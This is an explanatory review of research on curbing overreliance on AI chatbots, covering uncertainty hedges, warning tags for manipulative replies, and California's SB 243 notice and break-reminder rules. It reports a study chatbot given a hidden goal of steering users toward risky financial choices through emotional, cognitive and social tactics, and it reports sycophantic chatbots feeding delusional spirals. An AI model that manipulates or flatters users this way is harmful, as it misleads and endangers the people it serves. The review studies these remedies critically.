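Hedges address false confidence. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The experiment may have been too small to detect the effects of impersonal hedges, so it doesn't prove that the pronoun matters.

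*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's reliance on an answer depended far more on how much doubt it expressed than on whether it used "I". People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the same share of those that began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and on 92% each for "I'm completely sure it's" and the impersonal "With high certainty it's".

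Newer studies have examined whether hedges appear on the answers that need them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle pieces to place. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right piece. With its usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, plus a hedge whenever they knew the move was wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The description contributed to the drop, but the hedge itself lowered acceptance of wrong moves from 59% to about a third.

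A real chatbot has no such answer key. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, many accompanied correct moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. This increase in underreliance is a serious drawback in a remedy meant to help people decide.

Models' unprompted hedges are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. Someone who rejected every hedged answer would discard some right answers and still accept most of the wrong ones.

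More detailed signals of uncertainty can make overreliance worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the signals as a substitute for checking the answer themselves.

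Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests that designers use first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire. Companies have little other incentive to use hedges, because hedges lower people's confidence in the product, and Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

### Flagging manipulation during the chat

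An interface can warn people about persuasion while it is happening. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested such warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering the person towards high-risk financial decisions.

About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small tags then appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might work on them and what hidden goal it might serve.

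People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale in the ordinary window, compared with 3.3 points with the flags. People could benefit from the flags without arguing with the chatbot. Even with the flags, 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

The result may not apply to unplanned influence, because the researchers had told this chatbot to manipulate. Before each reply, it chose a tactic and a goal, and the interface took its tags from that plan. A chatbot that flatters users without being told to has no such plan for the interface to use. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but their AI classifier agreed with two human annotators barely more than chance (κ between 0.01 and 0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

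Shen and colleagues' results suggest that even a working detector might miss much of the influence. The tags cover flattery and emotional pressure, which are forms of agreement and warmth, but a calm statement that ibuprofen is "perfectly safe" might not match any tag.

The experiment also couldn't measure the harm of false alarms, because nobody talked to an honest chatbot. The flags lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. That was appropriate here, but the same loss of trust would be harmful if the chatbot were giving sound medical advice. Some participants may also have moved the slider less because the notice told them what the researchers were studying.

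A company has little incentive to label its own product's replies as manipulative. An independent browser tool could label them, but nobody has managed to build the detector it would need.

### Notices and reminders to take a break

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation,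 whichever is greater.

The law gives companies a strong incentive to display these notices, which cost almost nothing and don't change the model. The notices mainly target the sense of closeness that warmth creates and don't correct false confidence or agreement. The man on warfarin and Brooks both already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A child using a chatbot 14 hours a day would have received four break reminders daily, but the law wouldn't have required any for Brooks, who was 47.

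The evidence gives little reason to expect an "I am an AI" notice to help much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, an AI label didn't detectably weaken the effect of flattery. A warning about how the chatbot behaves might do more. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users informed about the chatbot's behavior had far fewer delusional spirals, as did trusting users whose bot could report only true items, though neither measure eliminated the spirals. But the informed users knew more than any short notice could tell people.

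Repetition may weaken a notice further. Smith and colleagues cite computer security research in which people stopped noticing warnings they saw often. They also cite experiments in which an adviser's disclosure of a conflict of interest could make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

Making people stop and think may work better than giving them information. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments suggest that forcing people to reflect before they accept an AI's answer can reduce overreliance, though it takes more effort. Access to sources may also help people identify wrong answers, although citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. Both remedies address false confidence. A company that wants its chatbot to feel quick and easy has little reason to require reflection.

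Break reminders have had even less testing. OpenAI added them for long sessions in 2025 but published no separate results for them, and its figures of 65% to 80% describe the model's replies. California's law won't fill this gap, because the annual reports it requires from July 2027 must include the number of crisis referrals operators issued but not whether users took breaks.
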